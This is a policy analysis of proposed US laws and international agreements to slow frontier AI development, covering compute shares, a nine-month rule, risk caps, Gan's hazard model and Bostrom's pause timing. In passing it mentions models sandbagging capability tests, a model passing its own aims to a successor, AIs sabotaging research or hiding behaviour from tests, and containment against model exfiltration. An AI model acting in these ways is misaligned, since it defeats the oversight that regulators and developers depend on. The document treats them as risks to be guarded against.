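A law could remove two obstacles to the voluntary pauses of 2026 by requiring all US competitors to slow down and by removing the risk that they would be prosecuted as a cartel for doing so. In August 2026, a week after the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, the AI Futures Project published four options for such a law. The group had spent most of a week on them and called them tentative. It would start with the option that is easiest to introduce, move to one of the two intermediate options, and work towards the one it thinks best.

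### A pause, or limits on computing power

The first option is a temporary ban on improving frontier models, including models that a company uses only internally. The government could enforce it by requiring each company to use its chips only for customer inference, which means running finished models to answer customers' requests, and to leave any spare chips idle. The company would keep its revenue but have no computing power left for training.

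The company would also have no computing power left for its own safety experiments, although outside researchers could still use its models as customers. The group would like to reserve some computing power for safety during a pause, but thinks this would be hard to arrange quickly, so it treats the pause as a stopgap.

Under the second option, companies would have to spend at least 70% of their computing power on customers and 25% on published safety research, leaving at most 5% for capability research. Leading companies now use more computing power to develop new models than to serve customers, according to *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026). If development takes half of a company's computing power today, the 5% limit would cut that share to a tenth of its current size. Progress would probably slow less than tenfold, because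 researchers would drop their least promising experiments first.

Auditors with the same access as employees would check how companies used their computing power, and would have to watch for disguised research. For example, a company could sell inference to an outside firm, which would use it to produce training data and sell the data back. The AI Futures Project proposes a ban on companies buying AI-generated data or training on customers' data, backed by heavy penalties and protection for whistleblowers.

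The government would also test how fast the models were improving and adjust the shares. A company might train its models to do badly on these tests. The group thinks auditors could probably catch this by giving the models extra training on the tested skills and having AI systems search the company's research for signs of cheating.

### Separating safety research from capability research

A regulator that stops capability research can easily stop safety research as well. Carlsmith argues that much of the difficulty of restraint lies in permitting the alignment research that the delay is meant to make time for. A total shutdown avoids having to decide which research to permit, but wastes much of the time it gains. Deciding is hard because the same work can advance both safety and capabilities, as RLHF did. A company also knows far more than an inspector about what an experiment is for, and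 has a commercial reason to describe capability work as safety work.

The AI Futures Project proposes requiring companies to publish, by default, all results and code from the computing power they set aside for safety. A company that used that computing power for capability research would pay the full cost and share the benefit with every competitor. Inspectors would mainly have to check that the company had published the work, without judging its purpose.

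Publication could also hinder safety research. If companies had to reveal their production code, they might keep it out of safety experiments, and researchers would then test their methods on systems unlike the ones that matter. The group would therefore let companies withhold some code, such as code that reveals a model's design. Companies could also ask auditors for further exceptions. The safety share would start at about 5%, small enough to tolerate even if companies used all of it for capabilities, and rise to 25% once the arrangement worked.

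Publication removes much of the motive for disguising capability research as safety research, but genuine safety research can still advance capabilities. The group assumes in its modelling that the 25% of computing power used for safety would advance capabilities as much as another 5% used directly for capability research, raising the effective capability share from 5% to 10%. If computing power used for safety were half as useful for capabilities as computing power used directly for them, the effective share would be 17.5%. Competitors abroad could also read the published results. Nobody has measured this spillover, and a small trial would be worth running partly because it could show how large it is.

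The group considers a second remedy about as good as publication. Companies would keep their safety research private, while auditors checked that it was safety research and estimated how much it would advance AI capabilities. This would protect trade secrets and let researchers use production systems, but it would again depend on auditors' judgement.

### The nine-month rule

The third option would legally limit AI assistance in AI research to models that finished training at least nine months earlier.

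The rule would delay the use of each model to help build the next. A model that finished training in January could not work on its successors until October. Companies would probably release many models to the public before using them for their own research, so outsiders would have more time to discover problems. The rule would cause the most delay if AI were improving very quickly. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself could accept the rule because they would expect it to change little.

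However, the limit would rise over time. A nine-month-old model in 2028 would probably be far more capable than one in 2026, and might be dangerous. The AI Futures Project also considered a fixed ceiling on capability, but thought one country could maintain it alone only if it were fairly high.

The rule's effect on safety research depends largely on whether safety researchers are exempt. Suppose dangerous AI would take 24 months to build without help from AI. The newest model makes safety research 4 times faster and capability research 3 times faster, while a nine-month-old model makes them 2 and 1.5 times faster, respectively. For simplicity, these multipliers stay constant.

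| Who may use the newest model | Months until dangerous AI | Pace of safety research | Safety work done, in unassisted months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 8 | 4 | 32 |
| Nobody | 16 | 2 | 32 |
| Safety researchers only | 16 | 4 | 64 |

The rule doubles the safety work if it includes an exemption. Without one, it doubles the calendar time but gains no useful time, because it halves both multipliers. It would lose useful time if older models were especially poor at safety research. A rule without an exemption might still be worth having, since it would give governments longer to prepare and delay the point at which AIs could sabotage research.

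The AI Futures Project would ideally exempt safety research, testing and monitoring, but would drop the exemptions if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to evade. In the example, dropping them would eliminate half the safety work. The group also suggests a compromise that would let companies do safety research only with the computing power reserved for published work. That seems better than dropping the exemption.

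Amodei's November outline for legislation included a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before companies could use powerful new models to develop their successors, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Anthropic's voluntary 14-day rule already exempts safety researchers.

A reader of the AI Futures Project's proposals raised two objections to the nine-month rule. First, capabilities could build up without real-world feedback on whether the models were aligned. Second, it would be hard to decide when training ends. If every update restarted the nine months, a company that corrected a safety flaw would lose the use of its model for research, but otherwise a company could present a new model as an update to an old one.

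### A cap on risk

The fourth option would limit danger directly. Outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate the probability that each company's work would cause an existential catastrophe over a given future period. The government would average these estimates for each company and require it to keep the average below a limit, such as 1% a month.

The AI Futures Project thinks this would be the best system if governments could run it well. A company that caught a model trying to pass its own aims to its successor could reduce its assessed risk by withdrawing the model, which might help more than a general slowdown. Competitors would have reason to agree on safer but less efficient methods. A company with strong evidence of safety could move faster and give its safety researchers better AI assistants sooner. Carlsmith favours a similar system, in which a company must convince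 a neutral regulator that its next step is safe, as aircraft makers must.

A limit of 1% a month is extremely lax by the standards of other industries. US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. But the AI Futures Project warns that companies might find even 1% very hard to meet during rapid AI progress. The 1% figure comes from its example with three frontier companies, in which regulation reduces the total risk of an AI takeover from 75% to about 40%. If the companies' risks are independent, 1% a month from each adds up to about 42% over 18 months, which is how long the example assumes it would take to get from Automated Coder to top-expert-dominating AI at full speed.

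But regulation is supposed to make that period longer. If it lasted 30 months and each company still ran a 1% risk every month, the total risk would be about 60%. To keep the total at 40%, the monthly limit would have to be just under 0.6%. A delay between these milestones helps only if it lowers the monthly risk enough to offset the extra months of exposure. A cap on the total risk over the whole period would handle this better than a fixed monthly cap.

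The risk estimates would be a weak point. METR's risk report on frontier companies, which the group cites as a precedent, gives no numerical probabilities. Companies would press assessors for low figures, and a government could use subjective estimates to punish a company it disliked. Companies might also neglect long-term alignment research under this system, since work that takes years to produce results does little to reduce this month's risk. Requiring them to devote a share of their computing power to safety would help counter this.

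### Early months and late months

The AI Futures Project values late months of delay more than early ones, partly because smarter AI can help by then. Its main criticism of its own second option, fixed computing shares, is therefore that most of the delay would come while AI was still relatively weak.

That pattern arises because progress speeds up. Suppose AI would pass through three stages in 12, 4 and 2 months at full speed, and a fixed share makes every stage take twice as long. The share adds 18 months in total, 12 in the first stage and only 2 in the last. This assumes that the share slows every stage equally.

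Suppose the safety research multiplier is 2 in the first stage, 5 in the second and 10 in the third. The added months are then worth 24, 20 and 20 months of unassisted work, or 64 in all. If regulators could put the whole 18-month delay in the last stage, it would be worth 180 months. With these invented figures, the timing of a delay matters nearly as much as its length.

Serial work makes the difference much smaller. If 30% of the work is serial, the overall multiplier again stays below about 3.3. With multipliers of 2, 2.7 and 3.2, the fixed share gains about 41 months of work and the late delay gains about 58, which is 1.4 times as much instead of 2.8.

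The advantage also depends on whether researchers can trust what the AI produces. With a late multiplier of 3.2 and an early one of 2, a late month is worth less than an early one if more than three-eighths of the late work is worthless. Sabotaged work could do harm, because people might rely on it. Late time is plausibly worth more, but the case for this is weakest if smarter AIs are also less trustworthy.

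The nine-month rule fits the claim better than fixed shares because it slows progress more at high capability levels. But without an exemption for safety research, it would keep the smarter AIs from doing the work that makes time at those levels valuable.

Beginning early also has practical advantages. The group notes that a government waiting for Automated Coder might change its mind, or recognise the milestone only after AI had passed more dangerous ones. Early rules would give officials practice and set a precedent. If companies' security is poor, keeping AI less capable for longer also leaves less for rivals to steal.

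In August the group was confident that aggressive pacing should start at roughly the Automated Coder milestone. Its members' median forecasts for that milestone ranged from 2027 to 2030. Some members thought starting it immediately would clearly be good, while others thought this would be neutral or only slightly good. All members supported an immediate trial of moderate pacing, and the group particularly recommended a safety share of 5 to 20%.

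### How long the United States could slow down alone

US rules would not bind Chinese companies, so the United States would use up its lead by slowing down, as a single company does when it slows down alone. Carlsmith describes a country or company that keeps holding back after others overtake it as "dropping out of the race."

The AI Futures Project put the raw US lead over China at about 4 to 8 months, but estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if the US halted, because much Chinese progress draws on American models and methods, which would stop improving. Chinese companies use algorithms discovered in the US and practise distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

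These figures imply that China would progress at only a third to two-thirds of its current speed without new American advances. The group did not explain how it arrived at the year, so it is best read as an informed guess. Under the first two options, US companies would still serve customers, and Chinese companies could keep distilling existing models. Compulsory publication would also give them new research to use. Both would help them catch up faster than they would after a complete halt.

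Theft could end the lead much sooner, since a country that stole the finished model would not need to do the research to catch up. The group argues that US companies could use the delay to improve security, and might then have a larger lead when models become dangerously capable than if they had raced ahead. That is possible, but only if the security work succeeds before someone steals the best existing models.

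Twelve months is also an upper limit for a country that wants to stay ahead. A government would probably let companies resume before China caught up, which might leave nine or ten months for safety research. The Institute for Progress estimates the present lead at about eight months and reports a US industry estimate that countering distillation could add about seven. It thinks stricter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment could add several more, and that the lead might exceed two years in the best case. If so, export controls could increase the time available for safety research, unless companies used the longer lead to advance capabilities.

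### A rule that waits for a threshold

Fist and colleagues, who wrote the institute's report, are more cautious about slowing development and do not think automated AI research justifies restrictions yet. They want the government to decide in advance which research activities would pose severe risks and at what threshold it should act. If a company crossed the threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power to wider use of existing AI, to safety research, or to society's defences against misuse, such as cyberattacks and engineered viruses.

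The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that evaluates AI, would write the guidelines. These would cover human oversight, the division of resources between capability and safety research, and ways to keep companies commercially viable while resources moved. Fist and colleagues want any early measure to meet five criteria:

- It targets only development that could cause serious and irreversible harm.
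- It slows the spread of existing AI as little as possible.
- It costs little, or brings clear benefits, even if the feared risks never appear.
- It does not put careful companies or countries at a disadvantage.
- It does not create a regulator that others could easily misuse.

This plan gains no calendar time until a company reaches the threshold, and even then AI could improve much faster than it does today. It could still gain useful time by moving computing power from capability research to safety research. It improves on fixed shares because it can save the delay for later, when each month is probably worth more.

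The threshold could come too late. Regulators would have to measure automated research accurately while it was speeding up, and companies do not have to disclose most of the relevant information. People who disagree about how fast AI will improve could accept a conditional rule more easily than an immediate slowdown, but they would still have to agree on the threshold.

### Who could impose the rules

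In its August proposals, the AI Futures Project said the US government could already, with little preparation, require companies to slow down, though it acknowledged that some options might need congressional approval. A reader commented on the project's blog that no existing statute authorises such rules. Federal agencies have only the powers that Congress gives them, and no statute mentions shares of computing power or limits on capability.

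The reader considered two possible substitutes. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act gives the president powers over foreign economic threats, but the Supreme Court had recently refused to let the president use it for peacetime tariffs. The Defense Production Act lets the government direct industrial production, but it is meant to increase output, so the reader doubted that courts would let officials use it to make data centres do less.

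Fist and colleagues describe a more modest use of that act. In January 2024 the government invoked it to collect information about frontier AI development, and in September it proposed a permanent reporting rule, which it never finalised. Requiring companies to leave chips idle would be much more intrusive than requiring reports.

The reader estimated that passing a new law, setting up an agency and writing enforceable rules would take four to six years. That is several times the year the rules are supposed to gain, and could easily run past the arrival of Automated Coder. Others replied that Congress has passed emergency laws within days, and that the executive branch had already put pressure on AI companies without a specific statute. These replies make a quick pause more plausible than the reader allowed, but they support the nine-month rule and the risk cap less, because both need auditors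 inside the companies for years. Bank examiners have a legal right of entry, but METR's employee-level access at Anthropic is voluntary, and another reader pointed out that a company could withdraw such access once an audit threatened its training.

Congress has considered several bills, but Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that in mid-September senators expected none of them to move soon. One House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. It was still in committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill covers only systems that companies offer to others and incidents outside structured testing. It might not have covered the July attack on Hugging Face, which began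 in a test and involved an unreleased model.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would go much further. The House version would pause work on systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations until a new federal department had hired its staff and written safety rules. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such systems during the pause. (Fine-tuning is further training that adjusts a finished model.) Safety researchers could still test released models and examine their workings, but unless the department issued its rules quickly, they would lose months of trying out ways to make those models safer.

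## A model of what a one-year pause buys

Proposals to slow AI development differ in what they let companies do with their computing power during the slowdown. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan uses a mathematical model to estimate how this affects the risk of catastrophe. In the model, a one-year pause leaves a 57% risk if companies use all their computing power to serve customers, but a 15% risk if they use the computing power freed from capability research for safety research.

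This working paper has a single author, who used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and write the simulations, then checked the output. Its main inputs come from the AI Futures Project's example of a cap on risk: 18 months from Automated Coder to top-expert-dominating AI, a 75% risk at full speed, and about 40% under regulation. Nobody has measured any of these quantities, so the model shows only what follows if the project's figures are roughly right.

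### How the model works

The model follows one frontier developer between the two milestones. At full speed, the developer uses 45% of its computing power for customers, 50% for capability research and 5% for safety research. Its total computing power doubles every six months. By the end, better AI models make capability research ten times as fast as at the start for the same computing power. Progress therefore accelerates, and the developer covers the second half of the capability range in the last 3 of the 18 months.

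The hazard at any moment is

[h(F) + k(F)·dF/dt]·e^(−S),

where F is the developer's capability, dF/dt is the speed at which capability is rising, and S is its stock of safety knowledge.

The term h(F) is the state hazard, the danger per month of operating a model of a given capability. This danger accumulates for as long as the model is in use. The term k(F)·dF/dt is the step hazard, the danger of moving to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. Its total depends on how far capability rises, not on how long the rise takes. If a developer takes twice as long to make the same advance and learns nothing about safety, the total state hazard doubles and the total step hazard stays the same, so the slowdown increases the overall danger.

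Safety knowledge reduces both hazards by the same proportion, and every extra 0.69 of S halves them. Gan adds up the hazard month by month to find the risk over a period. A cumulative hazard of H gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H), so the 75% risk at full speed corresponds to an H of 1.386.

### One year used in five ways

In the central example, the developer pauses for 12 months at Automated Coder, keeps 5% of its computing power on safety research, and gets no new chips. Each month of research cuts all later hazard by 8.3%. After a year, 36% is left, which lowers the later cumulative hazard from 1.386 to 0.493. Operating the existing model for another year adds 0.018, for a total of 0.511, or a 40% risk.

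The same equations give the risk if the developer uses the year differently. Gan reports all the risks below except the one for serving only customers.

| Use of the year | Safety research done, in months at the usual pace | Later hazard | Hazard while waiting | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 0 | 1.386 | 0 | 75% |
| All computing power serves customers | 6 | 0.827 | 0.022 | 57% |
| Safety research keeps its usual 5% | 12 | 0.493 | 0.018 | 40% |
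| Safety research also gets the 50% freed from capability research | 26 | 0.149 | 0.011 | 15% |
| All computing power goes to safety research | 33 | 0.082 | 0.009 | 9% |

One calendar year is thus worth 6 to 33 months of safety research. The customers-only year, which resembles the AI Futures Project's stopgap pause, reduces risk less than a third as much as the developer could by giving the freed computing power to safety research.

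In Gan's model, giving safety research all the computing power multiplies its share by 20 but makes learning only 2.74 times as fast. Gan assumes that half of all learning needs no dedicated computing power, because a developer learns something just by observing the models it operates. The other half grows with the square root of safety research's share. The square root of 20 is about 4.47, so the overall speedup is half of 1 plus half of 4.47, or 2.74. These proportions are illustrative. If safety research depended mainly on scarce people, extra chips would help even less.

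Gan chose the productivity of safety research so that the model would produce the 40% figure, so the figure is not evidence that a pause works. It was the AI Futures Project's estimate for a cap on risk, which Gan represents as a 12-month pause. If some of the cap's benefit came from safer training methods instead of extra research time, the model overstates what a month of safety research achieves. Comparing the rows is more informative, although the comparison still depends on the assumed returns to computing power.

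New chips would also keep arriving during a real pause. At the model's rate of growth, the developer would have four times as much computing power after a year. If it again used half of that for capability research, it would reach the final milestone only 5.2 months later than without the pause. This overhang would cancel more than half of the delay. It would cancel much less of the safety benefit, since most of the extra learning happens during the pause. In Gan's run with growing computing power, a pause that moves the freed computing power to safety leaves a 20% risk instead of 15%.

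### Learning first, then developing

Gan considers a regulator who limits both the danger and the delay. The regulator caps the hazard at 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6% for each of three companies, and allows no milestone to arrive more than 12 months late. The 12 months represent the time a rival country would need to catch up. The model does not include choices by the rival, but Gan studies agreements between countries in a separate paper.

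Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the cap. Safety research would have to halve the hazard almost six times to meet the cap. If all computing power goes to safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the developer needs at least 17.2 months of learning. It has 30 months, 18 for development at full speed and 12 of permitted delay.

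If safety research were half as productive as Gan assumes, the minimum would be more than 34 months, and no schedule could meet both limits. Productivity would have to be at least 57% of the assumed value for any schedule to work. That threshold is generous because it supposes the developer could put all its computing power into safety while still developing the final model.

Gan proposes a schedule called "learn, then replay", which comes close to the theoretical limit. For the first 12 months, the developer uses all its computing power for safety research. It then follows its original development path a year late. Because its computing power has quadrupled, it can match the original pace of capability research with 12.5% of the total instead of 50%, leaving 87.5% for safety.

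This schedule meets both limits if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. The risk of catastrophe is 8% at that minimum and 2% at the assumed productivity. Gan compares the 8% with the 75% risk at full speed, which understates the improvement because the full-speed risk would be nearly 90% if safety research were that much less productive.

In exchange for this safety, customers receive no AI services for 30 months, so they lose 100% of the services they would have received in the first two years. Gan values the loss over five years at 13% of the services they would otherwise have received. The percentage is small because computing power and model quality grow so fast that most of the five years' value comes near the end.

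A developer without customers for 30 months would also struggle to pay for chips. The model's whole schedule depends on the assumption that computing power keeps doubling anyway, so a government or very patient investors would have to pay for that growth.

If the regulator can be confident that safety research is at least as productive as assumed, the developer needs only 7.5 months of pure learning. During development, it uses 21% of its computing power for capability research, 40% for safety and 39% for customers. The five-year loss falls to 4.1%, though customers still lose about half of the first two years' services. The remaining risk is 8%, because the developer does only as much safety research as the cap requires.

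A monthly limit can still allow a high total risk. A developer that stayed at the cap for all 30 months would run a 77% risk. The schedule is much safer because its hazard stays far below the cap until near the end.

### When a month of pause helps most

The AI Futures Project expects late months of delay to be worth more than early ones. In the basic version of Gan's model, the opposite is true between Automated Coder and top-expert-dominating AI. The cumulative hazard that one more month of pause removes is

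(monthly gain in safety knowledge × hazard still ahead) − state hazard of the current model.

At the start this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. By month 15, when capability is halfway to the final milestone, a month removes only about 0.036, because the current model is much more dangerous to operate and new knowledge has less future hazard to reduce. From about month 16, pausing at the usual safety share does more harm than good.

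A year's pause at the start still leaves less risk than a pause at month 15, even if safety research is better late in the process. A quarter of the full-speed hazard has already built up by month 15, so a pause then would leave a total risk of 29% even if it removed all remaining danger. The pause at the start leaves 15% if the freed computing power goes to safety research.

Gan tests two changes that favour waiting. In one, safety research becomes three times as productive over the 18 months. In the other, half of what researchers learn at the start no longer applies to the final model.

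| Change | Best month to start a one-year pause | Risk if it starts at once | Risk at the best start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Productivity triples | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Half of early knowledge is lost | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Both | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Waiting lowers the risk noticeably only when both changes occur together, and even then by just three percentage points. The reduction is about six points if the full-speed period lasts 36 months instead of 18. The loss of knowledge doubles the remaining risk, so it matters far more than the start date.

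A legal cap can also determine when a pause has to start. With both changes in force and a looser cap of 0.15 a month, a one-year pause has to start between months 13.5 and 15.8, because too much of the knowledge fades before the final models arrive if it starts earlier, and the developer has already broken the cap if it starts later.

The model begins at Automated Coder, so these results do not support a pause years earlier. They also rest on the assumption that the danger ends once the developer reaches top-expert-dominating AI, for example because a trustworthy system of that kind would help make its successors safe. If the final AI stays dangerous, knowledge gained late protects people for longer. Gan finds that rules delaying development late do much better in that case, so the result against late pauses depends heavily on what happens after the period the model covers.

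### Bostrom's case for a late pause

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, recommends moving quickly towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) and then pausing briefly before full deployment. He expects a "safety windfall" once researchers have the actual system, because they can test it under controlled conditions and use it to speed up their own work. He divides the time after that into four phases:

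- very rapid safety progress for weeks to months
- fast progress for about a year
- moderate progress for several years
- very slow progress from then on.

In many of his scenarios, the best pause lasts from a few months to a few years and captures most of the windfall.

Bostrom reaches a different answer from Gan mainly because their models differ on when AI is dangerous. In Bostrom's model, AI causes a catastrophe only when its developers launch it. Waiting does harm because people go on dying of ordinary causes and miss the benefits of superintelligence. In Gan's model, a finished system is dangerous while it operates. Near the end of the full-speed path, operating the latest model for one month without advancing further would carry a risk of about 45%. A late pause makes sense only if developers can study such a system at far lower risk.

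The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face began in a test, which is evidence that an unreleased AI system can be dangerous. But a system studied on isolated computers should be less dangerous than one in general use, and Gan's model does not include this option. Better containment would move the model's results closer to Bostrom's. The value of a late pause therefore depends as much on security as on how quickly alignment researchers learn.

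Bostrom's simplest model gives the best waiting time, in years, as

(1/r)·ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)].

Here p is the risk of catastrophe if developers launch today, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces it. The ordinary yearly death rates before and after a successful launch are m₀ and m₁. Bostrom sets them at 1 in 40 and 1 in 1,400 because he assumes superintelligence would largely cure ageing.

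With a starting risk of 50%, the optimal choice under the formula is to launch at once if safety work removes only 1% of the risk a year, because waiting gains too little. The optimal wait is 9.4 years if safety work removes 10% a year, 3.9 years at 50% and 1.7 years at 90%. The wait is longest when safety research is slow but still useful.

As a rough comparison, using Gan's figures in this formula (a starting risk of 75% that falls by 64% a year) gives a wait of about 3.4 years and a risk at launch of just over 2%. Even a calculation that puts great weight on reaching superintelligence soon would thus favour a pause much longer than the one-year limit, which comes from fear of a rival.

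Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today. On that basis, his crudest comparison, between launching now and never launching, favours launching even at a risk of up to 97% that everyone dies. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Häggström fairly describes Bostrom's advice for the years before AGI but ignores his support for a pause afterwards. A reply in the LessWrong discussion *Optimal timing for superintelligence* defends the calculation as one component of a fuller ethical view. Giving weight to future generations would generally favour longer waits, because extinction would then be a far greater loss.

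Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire, and one of them is relevant to Gan's preference for starting early. If a pause comes too soon, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another when it would help more. The developer in Gan's model can pause at the best moment without making people less willing to accept another pause.

Another difference is that Gan's regulator commits to a rule before finding out how productive safety research is, while developers in one of Bostrom's models keep testing the system. They launch it sooner if it passes and wait longer if it fails. That model better describes what a sensible government would try to do, provided that a dangerous system cannot pass the tests by hiding its behaviour.

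### Adding AI help to the model

AI assistance that doubled the pace of safety research would double the productivity in Gan's equations, so the paper's runs at different levels of productivity come closest to testing the assistance route. Gan did not run the cases below, but they follow from the same equations. In each case, AI helps throughout the period between the milestones, and the pause is the same as in the central example, with safety research at its usual share and no new chips. Where AI doubles the pace of capability research, every stage takes half as long.

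| Additional AI help | Risk without a pause | Risk with a one-year pause |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 40% |
| Doubles safety research only | 32% | 6% |
| Doubles both kinds of research | 65% | 13% |
| Doubles capability research only | 87% | 53% |

If AI could speed up safety research alone, a speedup of about 1.8 times would match the one-year pause. If it speeds up safety and capability research equally, researchers gain no useful time, but the risk still falls from 75% to 65% because the developer spends half as long operating each dangerous model. Adding a pause then cuts the risk to 13%. In the least favourable case, AI speeds up only capability research, and the risk stays above 50% even with a one-year pause.

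The basic scenario is already pessimistic about AI's help with safety research. By the end of the period, AI makes capability research ten times as fast, but its help with safety research doesn't increase. Some of the 75% risk follows from that imbalance. Safety researchers would know more by the time the most dangerous systems arrived if better models also helped them.

Gan's own runs compare several rules at different levels of safety productivity. Each rule except the last delays at least one milestone by a year. Because Gan rescales the hazards to keep the full-speed risk at 75%, the runs show how much each rule adds at a given productivity, but not the direct benefit of better safety research.

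| Rule | Risk at a quarter of assumed productivity | Risk at assumed productivity | Risk at 1.5 times assumed productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares for safety and customers | 60% | 16% | 7% |
| Pause, with freed computing power used for safety | 54% | 20% | 10% |
| Pause, with all computing power used for customers | 69% | 63% | 58% |
| Only older models may help capability research | 87% | 68% | 55% |
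| Monthly cap on hazard | over 99% | 65% | 15% |
| More safety research at customers' expense, no delay | 68% | 46% | 34% |

Delay and good safety research reinforce each other. A pause that moves computing power to safety lowers the risk by 21 percentage points when safety research is weak and by 66 points when it is strong. The benefit of a customers-only pause grows by only about 10 points over the same range. If AI makes safety researchers more productive, a rule that keeps them from using computing power becomes more wasteful.

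The cap on risk, which the AI Futures Project favours in principle, is the rule most sensitive to research productivity in these runs. The simulated developer runs at full speed until it reaches the cap, then slows down and moves the freed computing power to safety. If its research is unproductive, it spends a long time operating models that are already dangerous. With the cap set for the assumed productivity, the delay would be 25 months if research were half as productive as assumed, and 52 months if it were a quarter as productive. A real company might withdraw a dangerous model or begin safety work before reaching the cap, so the table probably makes caps look worse than they need to be.

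Minimum shares and early pauses are the safer choice for a government that does not know how productive safety research is. They fix the length of the delay and put computing power into safety before models become very dangerous. They can still do harm if safety research achieves nothing. In that extreme case, minimum shares raise the risk by 5 points, and limiting capability research to older models raises it by 17.

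By contrast, a year's pause at the start would lower the risk by almost 5 points even if nobody learned anything, because the developer would resume with more chips and spend less time operating each later model. This odd result depends on the assumption that moving faster does not make each step more dangerous. If haste caused mistakes, catching up after the pause could raise the risk, as people who worry about an overhang expect.

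### Old knowledge and unmeasured productivity

Learning first works well in the model because, by assumption, safety knowledge gained from the AI at the Automated Coder milestone protects equally well against every later AI. The history of alignment research gives this assumption mixed support, since RLHF carried over to language models but much of the theory from the same years did not. A method that relies on reading an AI's written reasoning could stop working if later AIs no longer reasoned in readable words. If half of the early knowledge is lost by the final milestone, "learn, then replay" does not meet the cap even at the assumed productivity.

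In the model, every month of research also removes the same fraction of hazard, however long the research continues, whereas Carlsmith and Bostrom both expect diminishing returns. With all computing power devoted to safety, Gan's developer does nearly three years' worth of ordinary safety research in one year. If researchers ran out of useful experiments halfway through the pause, the second half would achieve much less, and the 9% and 15% risks in the first table would be too low.

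People who think the starting risk is far below 75% can still use the proportions. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median risk estimates of 5% to 10%. If the full-speed risk is 10% and a year at the usual safety share removes the same proportion of the hazard, the risk falls to just under 4%. The pause then lowers the risk by about 6 percentage points instead of 35, which would make a large loss of services or a dangerous confrontation with a rival harder to justify.

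A government cannot learn from any of this how productive safety research is. Developers can measure whether a particular behaviour becomes rarer, as OpenAI did with Astra, but nobody knows how to convert such a result into a monthly chance of catastrophe. Even a reliable lower bound on that productivity would be valuable. In Gan's scenario, a regulator who could raise the bound from 69% to 100% of the assumed productivity would give up 4.1% of five years' services to meet both limits, instead of 13%.

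## A US–China agreement to delay superintelligence

In Gan's model of a single developer, a pause can last no more than 12 months, because a rival country would then catch up. An agreement with the rival could remove that limit. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, recommends such an agreement in detail. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race. They let AI improve slowly to the level of top human experts, pause there in 2035 and restart in 2040. The project estimates that this gains ten years.

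### How each country would check the other

Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the scenario, explains the system of checks in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories make them, so inspectors could follow every new chip to a licensed buyer. Most existing chips sit in data centres too large to hide easily, and inspectors could use sales records to trace many of the others. The project estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5% of them. Both countries would then move their chips to data centres that the other could audit. The monitoring equipment does not exist yet, but Alexander thinks engineers could have it ready in one or two years.

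Customers would keep their privacy, but companies would have to publish what happens in the data centres they use for training, including model designs, training methods and alignment techniques. Both governments would enforce the same ceiling on capability and raise it at the same time.

A country that hid the remaining 1.5% of its chips could still run a secret project. The AI Futures Project calculates that such a project would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion, which is one reason the plan doesn't last fifty years. In the discussion *introduction for and reactions to plan a*, one reader worried that a secret project might find a brain-like design that needed far fewer chips. Another replied that such leaps have been rare, and saw no reason to expect much more effort to find one under Plan A. But by 2035 the world would have a vast number of expert-level AIs,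 and a government might use some of them to look for such a design.

Chip smuggling is a more immediate problem. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, said in a July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours (*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*) that China may not know where all its smuggled chips are. It could then be unable to prove that it was complying with an agreement, even if it wanted one. Kokotajlo therefore favors either enforcing US export controls properly or repealing them.

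He doubts that China's leaders want an agreement now, because they probably neither fear losing control of AI nor expect to lose the race in the long run. He thinks they might change their minds on either point, and guesses that the US would be harder to persuade because it is ahead. He has also come to think that the US should regulate its own companies first, then ask China to match the rules.

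### Which AI systems would do the safety research

Plan A combines coordinated delay with AI assistance. Kokotajlo described the safety work in four stages:

1. Developers build strong controls. Several AIs from different companies watch everything an AI does, while other AIs try to get past the monitoring so that people can repair its weaknesses.
2. Researchers use the slower pace to clean up training data, retrain models that turn out badly and study how they work inside. They aim for expert-level AIs that are honest in every situation anyone has tested, though perhaps not in all others.
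3. During the pause, a huge number of these AIs work on alignment. They might design new kinds of AI that people can understand from the start, or prove mathematically that a system will behave safely.
4. Once people are confident in the results, they allow more capable AI. If alignment is still unsolved in 2040, the pause continues.

The AIs in the third stage would be far more capable than the nine-month-old models in the US proposals. The plan keeps them below superintelligence and relies on containment in case they are misaligned. According to Alexander, the data centres' outgoing connections would be so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and guards would search people for storage devices. But an AI no better than a top expert may still be dangerous if a billion copies of it think a hundred times faster than people. The plan counts as limited AI assistance only if the controls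 work against all the copies together.

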